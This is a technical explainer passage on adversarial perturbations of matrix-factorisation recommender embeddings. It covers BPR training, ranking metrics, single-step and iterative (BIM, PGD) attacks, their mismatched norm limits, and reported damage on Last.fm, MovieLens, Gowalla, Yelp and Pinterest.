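# Iterative adversarial perturbations of recommender parameters, and whether they push a model below random ranking

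## How a ranking recommender is trained, scored and tested through its parameters

A recommender system ranks a catalogue of items, such as films, songs or shop products, for each user, with the items that user is likely to want first. Many recommenders store what they have learned from past behaviour as a large table of numbers, the model's parameters. An adversarial perturbation of those parameters is a small change computed to make the rankings as bad as possible. Researchers stress-test a trained model by limiting the size of this change, adding it to the parameters and measuring how much worse the recommendations get.

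*Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) brought this test to recommenders, using a single-step perturbation. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020) built the perturbation from many small steps. It reported much greater damage at the same stated limit and concluded that an undefended model can become "worse than a random recommender". Judging that claim requires knowing how the model produces a ranking and which rankings score well on the accuracy measures.

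### Learning from choices

Ranking recommenders are usually trained on implicit feedback, which records what people bought, watched or clicked rather than ratings they gave. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, start from the problem that these records contain only positive observations. A customer who has never bought a product may dislike it, or she may not have got round to it yet.

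Earlier methods often trained a model to output one for observed pairs of user and item and zero for all others. But the items in a user's unobserved pairs are the ones the system later has to rank, and a model flexible enough to fit the training data perfectly would score them all zero and could not order them. According to Rendle and colleagues, such methods produce usable rankings only because of safeguards against overfitting, such as regularisation, which penalises large parameters.

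Their own method trains on pairs of items. If user u chose item i but not item j, the method assumes that u prefers i to j. Pairs in which she chose both items or neither give no information about which she likes better, so every training example is a triple (u, i, j) of a user, an item she chose and an item she didn't.

Matrix factorisation (MF), the model used in nearly all the relevant experiments, scores items using embeddings. Each user u has a learned vector p_u, and each item i has a learned vector q_i. The score is their inner product, p_u·q_i, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

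Take embeddings with just two coordinates. Suppose p_u = (1.0, 0.5), the chosen item has q_i = (0.8, 0.4) and the unchosen item has q_j = (0.6, 0.4). Then

- p_u·q_i = 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0
- p_u·q_j = 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

and the chosen item ranks higher, by a margin of 0.2. Real models use more coordinates (64 in the main experiments of both He and colleagues and Anelli and colleagues) but the arithmetic is the same. One of the datasets in the 2020 experiments, a sample of listening records from the music service Last.fm, has 2,847 users and 33,164 items. That makes 36,011 vectors, or about 2.3 million numbers, and in this form of the model there is nothing else to perturb.

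Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) is the training loss that turns the triples into embeddings. For one triple it is

−ln σ(p_u·q_i − p_u·q_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any margin to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the user prefers i to j. For the margin of 0.2 above, σ is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. If training widens the margin to 3, σ rises to 0.95 and the loss drops to 0.05. Training lowers the sum of these losses over the triples, normally with a regularisation term added.

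The formula follows from statistical assumptions. Rendle and colleagues assume that users act independently, that a user's preference within each pair is independent of her preferences within all other pairs, and that the parameters follow a normal distribution around zero before any data are seen. The most probable parameters given the data then minimise the sum of −ln σ terms plus a penalty on the squared length of the parameters. The independence of pairs is a working assumption that cannot be strictly true, since someone who prefers a to b and b to c ought to prefer a to c. Anelli and colleagues trained their undefended model, BPR-MF, without the penalty, which is relevant when judging how well it withstands a perturbation.

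The loss is the one used in logistic regression, applied to a yes-or-no classifier whose input is the difference between two scores and whose correct answer is always "yes, i above j". Rendle and colleagues also note that their method classifies the difference between two predictions instead of trying to predict a number for each item. This gave He and colleagues reason to suspect a weakness, because work on image recognition had already shown that small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an accurate classifier fail. A ranking model that classifies pairs may well fail in the same way.

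For each triple, training reduces the loss by shifting q_i along p_u, q_j the opposite way, and p_u along the difference q_i − q_j. These shifts are proportional to 1 − σ, which is 0.45 for a pair with a margin of 0.2 but only 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3. An adversary can follow the same directions in reverse, and the perturbation algorithms do roughly that.

No one computes the full sum, because it has so many terms. The Last.fm sample has 935,875 recorded interactions, and pairing each with every item its user did not choose gives about 30 billion triples. Rendle and colleagues instead draw triples at random and update the embeddings after each draw. On data from an online shop, this method converged much faster than going through the triples user by user, where many consecutive updates involve the same user and item.

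### Scoring a ranked list

These researchers all use leave-one-out testing to measure how well a trained model ranks. For each user, they remove one interaction from the data before training, then check where the trained model ranks that item. Rendle and colleagues remove a random interaction. Anelli and colleagues remove the latest one in MovieLens 1M, a set of film ratings that they convert to yes-or-no interactions, and a random one in the Last.fm data.

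The model then scores the catalogue for each user, and the experimenters remove every item that the user already had in the training data. Training has pushed those items to the top of the ranking, so leaving them in would lower the held-out item's rank. The remaining list contains one item known to be relevant and thousands of others that count as irrelevant, although the user might have enjoyed many of them.

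Recall@10 is in general the share of a user's relevant items that appear in her first ten places. With a single held-out item it can only be 1 or 0 for each user, so the average is the fraction of users whose item made the top ten. (Precision@10, which the 2020 results also include, is then just recall divided by ten and adds no information.)

The other main measure, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), also takes account of the held-out item's place in the ranking. An item in place k scores 1 / log₂(k + 1) if k is at most ten and 0 otherwise, so first place scores 1, second 0.63, third 0.50 and tenth 0.29.

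nDCG is normalised by dividing by the best total that any ordering could earn, which is 1 when there is one relevant item. Merra's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021), which contains the same experiments as the 2020 paper, gives a formula whose divisor adds up the weights of all ten places, about 4.54. That divisor would cap nDCG@10 at 0.22 under leave-one-out testing. But the thesis reports an average of 0.2421 for one unperturbed model on Last.fm, so the experiments must have used the ordinary divisor of 1. The choice of divisor would change any comparison with a random baseline by a factor of more than four.

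Item coverage is the number of different items that appear in at least one user's top ten, regardless of relevance. Anelli and colleagues report it as a count, whereas the general definition in Merra's background chapter is a percentage of the catalogue. On Last.fm, coverage cannot reach the full catalogue of 33,164 items, because 2,847 lists of ten hold at most 28,470. A low count means that the model shows the same few items to everybody, but a high count may mean either that the lists are varied and suit their users or that they no longer match users' preferences.

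AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of relevant–irrelevant pairs that the model puts in the right order. With one held-out item, it is the share of the other candidates that this item outranks. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Of all these measures, AUC is the closest to the training loss. Rendle and colleagues show that, apart from a normalising constant and the penalty on parameters, the two differ only in how they treat a margin. AUC counts a pair as right or wrong, while BPR uses the smooth function ln σ, which can be optimised by following its slope.

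AUC and the top-ten measures can part company badly. Imagine one user with 101 candidate items, of which one is the held-out item, and let that item slide down the list:

| Place of the held-out item | AUC | recall@10 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A held-out item ranked 11th against 100 others still beats 90 of them, but its recall@10 and nDCG@10 are already zero, the same as if it ranked last. The gap between AUC and these two measures can be larger in a larger catalogue. The average Last.fm user in the sample has about 329 recorded interactions, which leaves roughly 32,800 candidates. If a held-out item drops from first place to 3,000th among them, its recall@10 and nDCG@10 fall to zero while its AUC is still about 0.91.

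Part of the reason is that most pairs are easy to order. Users seldom choose obscure items, and ranking them low requires no knowledge of individual taste. On a sample of Netflix data, Rendle and colleagues calculated that a system showing every user the same list could not exceed an AUC of 0.8801, and that ordering items by their popularity in the test data reaches 0.8794.

The perturbation experiments show something close to this split, though they weren't designed to. In one, He and colleagues perturbed a model trained on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places. At one setting, nDCG@100 on the held-out items, which measures the top of the list, fell by 55.4%, while accuracy on training pairs fell by only 5.1%. This accuracy is not a test AUC, because the pairs came from the training data, with one sampled unchosen item for each chosen one. But it does measure how many pairs the model orders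 correctly, so a collapse in nDCG does not by itself establish that a model has lost everything it learned about its users.

The two groups also disagree about how long the list should be. He et al. report their main comparisons only at 50 and 100 places, because results for shorter lists vary widely when a model ranks the whole catalogue. They add that such a model typically serves as a first filter, picking out hundreds of candidates for a second model to re-order. Anelli et al. cut the list at ten to come nearer to what customers see. That is a fair reason, but results for such short lists still vary widely. If recall@10 on the Last.fm sample falls to 0.005, for example, the figure rests on about 14 users.

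### Why the perturbation goes into the parameters

In image recognition, the adversary changes the input. A photograph is a grid of continuous values, and the adversary can shift each of them by an amount too small for the eye to notice. A photo of a panda still shows a panda after this change, so a classifier that now labels it "gibbon" is wrong.

A pure matrix factorisation model has no input of this kind. It receives a user number and an item number. He and colleagues observe that changing the user in a triple (u, i, j) gives a triple about a different person, for whom the opposite preference may be correct. User 4,018 is not a slightly altered version of user 4,017. Merra describes the same obstacle from inside the model, which uses the two numbers only to look up a row in the table of user embeddings and a row in the table of item embeddings. An adversary who swaps one item number for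 another has not disturbed the item's score. He has asked for the score of another item. (Recommenders that also process product photographs are a different case, and Merra perturbs the photographs there.)

He and colleagues therefore moved the test to the embeddings, which are continuous. In the two-coordinate example, subtracting 0.15 from the first coordinate of q_i and adding 0.15 to the first coordinate of q_j changes the scores to 0.85 for the chosen item and 0.95 for the unchosen one. This reverses their order, although each vector moves by at most about a fifth of its length.

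It is harder to judge whether a change is small in a model's parameters than in a photograph. People can see whether a photograph looks different, but they can't tell by looking at an embedding whether a shift of 0.15 is negligible. A robust model should be fairly insensitive to small changes in its parameters, so He and colleagues add random changes of the same size as the deliberate ones and check whether the deliberate ones do much more harm. This comparison works only if both kinds of change are the same size, which depends on how size is measured.

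Another difference from images is that an adversary can perturb one photograph without changing the classifier's output for any other, whereas an item's embedding is used to score that item for every user. A change to the embedding that lowers the item's score for one user may raise it for another. The adversary therefore computes a single perturbation for the whole system, using the loss over many users.

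### What the test is for

Anelli et al. perturb a recommender's parameters to find out whether training can produce parameters that a small variation would ruin. Their example of such a variation is an ordinary update when new users or products join the system. They write that the scenario has nothing to do with an adversary who enters a recommender and changes its parameters. He et al. had the related purpose of finding a training method that would generalise better, because they took the existence of effective perturbations as a sign that the model had overfitted its training data.

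The stated aims vary, however. The introduction to the 2020 paper also describes steering recommendations towards "engineered — and often illegitimate" ends, such as damaging trust in a competitor's shop. *MSAP* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2021), the version published a year later, describes the aim as studying robustness under powerful methods. Merra's thesis uses the most security language. It divides the risks to recommenders into attacks on integrity, which push a particular item up or down, and attacks on availability, which try to make the recommendations useless, and it places many-step perturbations under availability. Merra also calls parameter perturbations "ideal attacks" for studying stability in the worst case. He concedes that the conditions for them may seldom arise in practice, but again suggests that a few well-meaning users could trigger an update with the same effect.

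The argument for the test's practical relevance depends largely on the idea that a routine update could damage a model as an adversary does, and that idea is weaker than it sounds. An update after new users arrive is further training, which moves the embeddings to lower the loss on the new data, whereas the adversary moves them in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The two directions could coincide for some users, but nothing makes them do so, and Anelli and colleagues perturb finished models without adding users or items to see what an update does. Their test can show that a damaging direction exists within a given distance of the trained parameters, but not how often routine maintenance would move the model that way. An attacker would choose that direction deliberately, but would first need to be able to read and overwrite the embeddings.

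## How single-step and iterative perturbations are computed

The gradient of a model's loss with respect to its parameters is the direction that raises the loss fastest. For matrix factorisation trained with BPR, deriving this gradient takes a few lines of calculus. All the perturbation methods use it, but they differ in how often they recompute it and how they limit the total change. The difference in limits is easy to miss because the recommender papers write both limits as ε.

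### The gradient for one triple

For a triple (u, i, j), write m for the margin p_u·(q_i − q_j), so that the BPR loss is −ln σ(m). The derivative of ln x is 1/x, and the derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the loss changes with the margin at the rate

−(1/σ(m)) × σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) = −(1 − σ(m)).

The margin in turn depends on three vectors. Its derivative is q_i − q_j with respect to p_u, p_u with respect to q_i, and −p_u with respect to q_j. Multiplying each by the rate above gives the three gradients:

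- for p_u: −(1 − σ(m)) (q_i − q_j)
- for q_i: −(1 − σ(m)) p_u
- for q_j: +(1 − σ(m)) p_u

He and colleagues derive the general form, which holds for any recommender whose scores are differentiable, and the inner-product case follows by substitution.

Training moves the vectors against these gradients. An adversary moves them along the gradients instead, and each of the three shifts lowers the margin.

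The factor 1 − σ(m) scales all three gradients equally without changing their directions. It is 0.047 at a margin of 3 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The directions depend on the current vectors. The user's gradient lies along the difference between the item vectors, and the items' gradients lie along the user vector. Once the vectors have moved, the old gradient may point in the wrong direction.

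### The single step

He and colleagues define the adversarial perturbation as the change Δ that makes the BPR loss as large as possible while its L2 norm stays within ε. They can't compute this maximum exactly, because the score multiplies one set of parameters by another and the loss then bends the result through σ. Instead they treat the loss as a straight line near the trained parameters:

L(Θ + Δ) ≈ L(Θ) + Γ·Δ

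Here Θ stands for all the embeddings and Γ for the gradient of the loss. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points the same way as Γ makes Γ·Δ largest, and a longer change makes it larger still. The best choice under the straight-line approximation therefore uses the whole budget:

Δ = ε·Γ/‖Γ‖

A footnote specifies that the limit applies to each embedding vector and not to the whole matrix. The same argument then works vector by vector, so each user and each item moves a distance ε along its own gradient. (He and colleagues call this a "max-norm constraint", which is confusing, since many authors use "max norm" for a cap on the largest coordinate.)

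Anelli and colleagues call the rule FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, although it doesn't use the sign. The original FGSM comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). It adds ε times the sign of the gradient to every coordinate of the image, according to the documentation of *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks on image classifiers. Its ε limits the L∞ norm, the largest change to any one coordinate. Both rules maximize a linear approximation of the loss, but under different limits. If each coordinate can change independently by up to ε, the best perturbation moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Under a limit on the vector's length, coordinates with larger gradients should change more.

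Dividing by ‖Γ‖ also keeps the step from shrinking when the gradient is small, which matters for a well-trained model. Suppose a triple has a margin of 3 and the difference q_i − q_j has length 2. The gradient for p_u then has length 0.047 × 2, or about 0.095. Multiplying it by 0.5 would move p_u by less than 0.05, whereas the normalised step moves it by 0.5. At a margin of 10, with the same q_i − q_j, the raw step would be about 0.00005 and the normalised step would still be 0.5.

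The loss is nearly flat around pairs that the model has learned well, so steps proportional to the raw gradient would be tiny. A tester might conclude that the model is robust when its parameters have barely changed. Normalising the gradient restores the step length unless the computed gradient is zero. This can happen in 32-bit arithmetic, where σ(m) rounds to exactly 1 once the margin m passes about 17, so code that computes 1 − σ(m) by subtraction returns a gradient of zero.

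### Repeating the step

One remedy for an outdated gradient is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Anelli and colleagues adapted two methods that do this from research on images: the basic iterative method (BIM), which they credit to *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017), and projected gradient descent (PGD), which they credit to Madry and colleagues (2018).

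BIM needs a step size α, a number of iterations L and a budget ε. In the recommender version it runs as follows:

1. Start from the trained embeddings, with a perturbation of zero.
2. Compute the gradient Γ of the loss at the embeddings as they now stand, including any perturbation so far.
3. Add α·Γ/‖Γ‖ to the embeddings.
4. Compare every coordinate with its trained value. If the two differ by more than ε, set the coordinate to the nearest value within ε.
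5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until L iterations are complete, then rank the items with the result.

The fourth step clips each coordinate to within ε of its trained value. If training left a coordinate at 0.30 and ε is 0.5, the coordinate may take any value from −0.20 to 0.80, and if an update moves it to 0.86, clipping returns it to 0.80. The range stays centred on the trained value in every iteration, so repeated updates can't move the coordinate further than ε from it.

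PGD differs from BIM only in starting from a random perturbation, drawn from a uniform distribution. BIM is also a projected gradient method, because setting each coordinate to its nearest permitted value is a projection. Anelli and colleagues tried both because earlier work had found the random start more effective against image classifiers, and nobody had checked whether this was true of recommenders. Each iteration needs a new gradient, so either method takes about L times as much computation as the single-step method.

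For the recommender version, Anelli and colleagues define ‖·‖ as the L2 norm but don't specify whether they normalise each embedding separately or the whole matrix at once. They also don't give the range of PGD's random start. Merra's thesis names a public code repository, sisinflab/MSAP, where both details can be checked.

Separate normalisation is the more plausible reading, and the calculations that follow assume it. It is the rule in He and colleagues' footnote, and Anelli and colleagues present their single step as the same method. Under the alternative, the 36,011 embeddings of the Last.fm sample would share a single L2 length of 0.5. If they shared it equally, each would move by only 0.0026, which seems unlikely to have caused the damage that the single step did in Anelli and colleagues' experiments.

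The range of the random start affects how much PGD differs from BIM. If PGD draws each coordinate from the full permitted range of −0.5 to 0.5, a vector of 64 coordinates starts about 2.3 away from its trained position, more than four times the distance the single step would move it. With a much narrower range, PGD would be almost the same procedure as BIM.

### Two limits called ε

Anelli and colleagues describe their comparison as having a fixed budget, with ε = 0.5 for the single step and for both iterative methods. But in the single step, 0.5 is the L2 length of the change to each embedding, whereas in BIM and PGD it is the most that any one coordinate may change.

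The permitted region for one embedding is a ball in the first case and a box in the second. The ball fits entirely inside the box and touches it only at the centre of each face. With 64 coordinates, the corners of the box are much further away. A change of 0.5 in every coordinate has L2 length

√(64 × 0.5²) = 8 × 0.5 = 4.

| | L2 length at most 0.5 | each coordinate within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible change to one coordinate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
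| Largest change that all 64 coordinates can make together | 0.0625 each | 0.5 each |
| Largest L2 length of the whole change | 0.5 | 4 |

The gap grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so it would be wider for larger embeddings. With 64 coordinates, the cap would have to be 0.0625 to keep the box inside the ball.

Whether an iterative method gets near the corners of the box depends on its step size. Anelli and colleagues set α to ε/4, which is 0.125 here. Four steps in a straight line cover 0.5, the length of the single step. Twenty-five steps can cover up to 3.125, and 32 can reach a corner. Clipping may not affect any of these steps. If a vector's movement spreads evenly over its 64 coordinates, each step changes a coordinate by about 0.016, and no coordinate reaches its limit until step 32.

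The normalised gradient is the best single step under an L2 limit, and the sign of the gradient is the best one under a cap on each coordinate. Anelli and colleagues combine the normalised step with the cap, which is legitimate because the step rule and the limit on the perturbation can be chosen separately. In a chapter on product photographs, Merra describes one attack that moves pixels by the sign of the gradient and another that adds the raw gradient, both clipped to the same L∞ limit. In the comparison on embeddings, however, the attacks do not share a limit, since the single step stays within an L2 length of 0.5 and the iterative methods do not.

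The difference in units also affects the claim by Anelli and colleagues that 25 iterations with ε of about 0.1 do roughly the same damage as the single step with ε = 0.5, using a fifth of the budget. At ε = 0.1 the step size is 0.025, so 25 steps can travel at most 0.625 in L2 length, and the box allows lengths up to 0.8. Measured by length, the iterative perturbation may therefore be slightly larger than the single step it matches. This would be expected if repeating the gradient step gave little advantage over so short a distance, although a value of ε read off a curve can't establish this precisely.

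Even with an agreed limit, ε and L don't determine how strong the test is, because the step size also matters. Elliot, a software framework for recommender experiments, includes its own version of the multi-step perturbation and documents a default step size of 2.5·ε/L. The steps can therefore travel at most 2.5 times ε in total, however many iterations the tester runs. For ε = 0.5 that maximum is 1.25, compared with 3.125 after 25 steps in Anelli and colleagues' setting. A sample configuration in the same documentation has a budget of 0.1 and 20 steps of 0.00001. Those steps would travel at most 0.0002, so the perturbation would never reach the budget.

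### One triple worked through

A single triple is enough to show how the region and the repeated gradients interact. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from a trained model.

Suppose p_u has length 1.5 and the difference q_i − q_j has length 2. Both vectors point in the same direction and are spread evenly over 64 coordinates, so each coordinate of p_u is 0.1875 and each coordinate of the difference is 0.25. The margin is 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the model ranks the chosen item first with some confidence. Suppose also that this triple is the only one in the loss.

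All the gradients now lie along one line, so we only need to track the lengths of p_u and q_i − q_j, counting a length as negative if its vector has reversed direction. A step of length s reduces the length of p_u by s. It also moves q_i and q_j by s each in opposite directions, which reduces the length of their difference by 2s.

The single step with s = 0.5 reduces p_u from 1.5 to 1 and the difference from 2 to 1. The margin drops from 3 to 1, but the chosen item still ranks first.

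Random changes of the same length would change the margin far less. In 64 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so most of the movement has no effect on the margin. If each of the three vectors moves by 0.5 in a random direction, the margin typically rises or falls by about 0.19, whereas the deliberate step lowers it by 2. This geometry underlies He and colleagues' comparison with random noise.

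Now take 25 BIM steps of 0.125 with each coordinate capped at ±0.5:

| Steps taken | Length of p_u | Length of q_i − q_j | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 16 | 1.375 | −2 | −2.75 |
| 25 | 2.5 | −4.25 | −10.6 |

After four steps, BIM reaches the point where the single step ended. After eight, the two items have the same embedding and therefore the same score. The user's gradient is then zero, because moving p_u doesn't change the difference between identical items' scores. The items' gradients still lie along p_u, so the ninth step moves the unchosen item's score above the chosen item's. The table assumes that p_u doesn't move during that step. If rounding moved it in either direction, the final margin would be between about −10.1 and −11.2.

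From then on, the user's gradient points the other way. While the chosen item was ahead, shortening p_u helped the adversary by shrinking that item's lead. Now that the other item is ahead, the adversary gains by lengthening p_u, which widens the gap. BIM recomputes the gradient at each step, so it follows this reversal. In the last sixteen steps, the length of the user's vector grows from 0.5 to 2.5 while the items continue to move apart.

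Every perturbation so far stays inside the box, so clipping has had no effect. Each item has moved 3.125 in total, or 0.39 per coordinate, and p_u has never been more than 1 from its starting point. If the iterations continued, the items would reach a corner of the box after 32 steps and the user after 49. The margin would then be −33, the lowest any perturbation in this box can produce.

If the adversary instead covers the same 3.125 in one step, the signed length of p_u becomes 1.5 − 3.125 = −1.625 and the difference becomes 2 − 6.25 = −4.25. Both vectors have reversed direction, so their product is positive, and the perturbation more than doubles the margin in favor of the right answer, to about +6.9. The original sign-based FGSM, with the same cap of 0.5 per coordinate, would overshoot further, moving each vector by 4 and leaving a margin of +15.

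Some single steps reverse the order, but only slightly. The margin after one step of length s is (1.5 − s)(2 − 2s), which is negative only when s is between 1 and 1.5. Its minimum is −0.125, at s = 1.25.

The remaining combination is to repeat the gradient step and, after each one, have the adversary rescale any vector's change that exceeds an L2 length of 0.5. The first four steps bring the margin to 1. The fifth would exceed the limit, and rescaling returns the margin to 1. No other method could lower the margin further within this limit. A change of 0.5 can turn a vector of length 1.5 by at most 19.5 degrees. Changes to both items can alter their difference by up to 1, which turns a vector of length 2 by at most 30 degrees. Two vectors that began parallel therefore end less than 50 degrees apart, so their inner product stays positive.

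So no method can reverse this pair without leaving the ball of radius 0.5. A single well-chosen step that leaves the ball can reverse the pair slightly, but a large reversal requires both a larger perturbation and recomputed gradients. The margin also depends on the step size. With Elliot's default of 0.05 per step, 25 iterations in the same box would end at a margin of −0.35 instead of −10.6.

PGD's random start would seldom reverse the pair by itself, so nearly all of the effect comes from the steps that follow. Even if the start were drawn from the whole box, the margin would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, and would fall below zero in about one draw in a hundred.

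### Many triples at once

In a trained recommender, every user and every item belongs to many triples, and the gradient for each embedding is a sum over them. For a user, it is

Γ(p_u) = −Σ (1 − σ(m)) (q_i − q_j),

where the sum runs over all her triples in the loss. An item's gradient has two parts. Users who chose the item push its vector away from their own, and users for whom it serves as the unchosen item pull it towards theirs.

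Normalising cancelled the factor 1 − σ(m) for a single triple, but in the sum this factor weights each pair. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.047, while one with a margin near 0 has a weight of about 0.5. Normalising the sum restores the length of the step but doesn't change the relative weights, so the first step mainly targets pairs that the model barely separates or already ranks wrongly.

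Once the perturbation reverses a pair, the weight of that pair rises towards 1, and later steps keep pushing its scores apart even though its order can't get any worse. In the worked example, the sixteen steps after the reversal raised the loss from about 0.76 to 10.6 without changing the order of the two items. This happens because the adversary maximises the BPR loss, which is only a proxy for damage to the top of the list.

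Shared items also limit the adversary. An item in the Last.fm sample has about 28 listeners on average. If their vectors were all perpendicular to one another, equally long and equally weighted, a step of 0.5 against all of them would move the item only 0.5/√28, or about 0.09, away from each. Listeners who share an item probably have similar vectors, so the true figure should be higher, but it can't reach 0.5 for every listener unless their vectors all point the same way. A step long enough to reverse an isolated triple may therefore leave many pairs in a real model in their original order, which makes the extra length that the box allows more useful to the adversary.

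Shared vectors also let a perturbation computed from training data affect the held-out items used to measure accuracy. A user's held-out item never appears as her chosen item in the training triples, but other users chose it, so the perturbation moves its vector away from theirs. If their tastes resemble hers, the item's vector moves away from hers too. Her own vector also moves away from the items she chose in training, and probably from similar items. Both changes lower her score for the held-out item.

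An embedding that appears in none of the triples used to compute a gradient has a gradient of zero, so the number of triples affects how many embeddings are perturbed. He and colleagues pair every recorded interaction with one randomly drawn unchosen item, which includes every user and item with a recorded interaction. The perturbation functions in Elliot take a batch of triples. A batch of 512, the size Anelli and colleagues used in training, contains at most 1,024 different items, or about 3% of the Last.fm catalogue.

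With so many competing directions, the worked triple doesn't show whether one long step would overshoot in a trained model. The vectors would not all reverse direction together, and some pairs would reverse while others recovered. A direct test would be to lengthen the single step on the same model until it moves the parameters as far as the iterative perturbation does. He and colleagues tried single steps of up to 2 on data from Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Anelli and colleagues kept their single step at 0.5 while they varied ε for the iterative methods, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of recomputing the gradients from the effect of moving the parameters farther.

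## What the experiments on undefended models found

He et al. compared a single adversarial step with random noise, and Anelli et al. compared a single step with many smaller ones. Both groups found that changes they regarded as small did heavy damage to BPR-MF. It is harder to tell how much of the extra damage from many steps comes from recomputing the gradient at each step.

### Deliberate and random changes of the same length

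He and colleagues trained the model until it converged, then changed every embedding with either the single-step perturbation or random noise under the same L2 limit. They tested this on Gowalla, with 54,156 users and 52,400 places, and on Pinterest, with 55,187 users and 9,916 images.

On Gowalla at ε = 0.4, the noise cut nDCG@100 by 1.6% and the deliberate step cut it by 21.2%, about 13 times as much. At ε = 1, the deliberate step cut nDCG@100 by 55.4%, as mentioned earlier, but accuracy on training pairs by only 5.1%. Similar damage on Pinterest took a longer step of ε = 2, which cut nDCG@100 by 57.8% and accuracy on training pairs by 10.1%.

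The factor of 13 applies only to that budget. In their summary of the Gowalla experiment, Anelli and colleagues report that at ε = 1 random noise does about 10% damage, so the deliberate step does five to six times as much as noise of the same size. Making both perturbations 2.5 times larger multiplied the deliberate damage by 2.6 and the random damage by about 6, which is close to 2.5 squared.

A random perturbation is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so its linear effects on accuracy cancel on average, and the remaining effect grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. An adversarial perturbation follows the gradient, so it keeps its linear effect. The relative gap between the two should therefore narrow as ε grows. Results from two budgets on one dataset can't establish a general pattern, though, and the 10% figure is rounded.

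He and colleagues also report the damage from the deliberate step at three budgets, with a third dataset, Yelp, which contains ratings of businesses. The last three columns show the loss of nDCG@100:

| Dataset | Items | User–item pairs with an interaction | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 52,400 | 0.04% | 26.3% | 53.0% | 78.0% |
| Yelp | 25,815 | 0.11% | 22.1% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
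| Pinterest | 9,916 | 0.27% | 9.5% | 25.1% | 55.7% |

The figures for Gowalla at ε = 1 and Pinterest at ε = 2 are both about two percentage points below the earlier ones. He and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from a separate training run or a new sample of unchosen items.

On all three datasets, longer steps did more damage, up to the longest step tested. The overshoot that a long single step causes in an isolated triple did not appear at these lengths.

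### Many steps on Last.fm and MovieLens

Anelli and colleagues trained BPR-MF on the Last.fm sample and on MovieLens 1M, which has 6,040 users, 3,706 films and 1,000,209 ratings. They trained for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a learning rate of 0.05. They then applied all three perturbations with ε = 0.5 and ran the iterative methods for up to 300 steps.

They describe 0.5 as the smallest perturbation that He and colleagues tried. That is true of the table above, but in the Gowalla comparison with noise, a step of 0.4 had already reduced nDCG by a fifth. They also don't report the length of the trained embedding vectors. A change of 0.5 is slight for a vector of length 10 but drastic for one of length 1, so calling the perturbation "minimal" assumes that the vectors are much longer than 0.5.

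Their undefended model had no penalty on large parameters, whereas He and colleagues tuned this penalty for the BPR-MF baseline in their accuracy comparison. It isn't clear which choice makes a model easier to attack. A model without the penalty may overfit and become more fragile. But He and colleagues found that the penalty shortens the embeddings, so a perturbation of fixed size would change each vector by a larger proportion.

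On Last.fm the damage from the iterative method was close to total:

| Perturbation (ε = 0.5) | nDCG@10 remaining | Share of nDCG@10 lost | Single-step nDCG@10 divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2033 | – | – |
| Single step | 0.1216 | 40.2% | 1 |
| PGD, 25 steps | 0.0080 | 96.1% | 15 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0060 | 97.0% | 20 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0.0051 | 97.5% | 24 |

The claim that PGD has 15 times the impact of the single step comes from the last column. Anelli and colleagues divide the accuracy that remains after the single step by the accuracy that remains after PGD. Their summary describes the result as a reduction in performance "by an amount of 15 times", which a reader could easily take to mean 15 times the damage. The single step removes about 40% of the accuracy and PGD about 96%, so PGD's loss is 2.4 times as large. Even a total loss of accuracy would have been only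 2.5 times the single step's loss.

The ratio of remainders also grows fast when little nDCG remains, and would be infinite if a perturbation left none. Between 25 and 50 steps, it rises from 15 to 24, although PGD removes only another 1.4% of the original nDCG.

For MovieLens, Anelli and colleagues report averages over the iterations for the iterative methods. They don't define the average exactly, and it includes early steps, when the perturbation was still small. Unperturbed nDCG@10 was 0.0447. It fell to 0.0368 (18% lower) after the single step, and averaged 0.0174 (61% lower) under BIM and 0.0172 (62% lower) under PGD. In terms of recall@10, the unperturbed model put the held-out film in the top ten for about 534 of the 6,040 users. That number fell to 447 after the single step and averaged 213 under the iterative methods.

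The two ways of comparing methods therefore rank the datasets differently. On the same kind of average, PGD left a twelfth as much accuracy as the single step on Last.fm and about half as much on MovieLens, which makes iteration look far more effective on Last.fm. Measured by accuracy lost, iteration looks more effective on MovieLens, where PGD removed 3.5 times as much as the single step, compared with 2.4 times on Last.fm.

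The MovieLens model showed no late collapse by step 150, which an average over iterations could have hidden. In the 2021 version, Anelli and colleagues divide the users into four groups of about equal size by number of interactions, and report nDCG@10 for each group after 150 steps. On MovieLens, the average of the four groups is 0.018 for BIM and 0.017 for PGD, so the model kept nearly two-fifths of its original nDCG. On Last.fm, the average for PGD is 0.005, the level it had reached by step 50.

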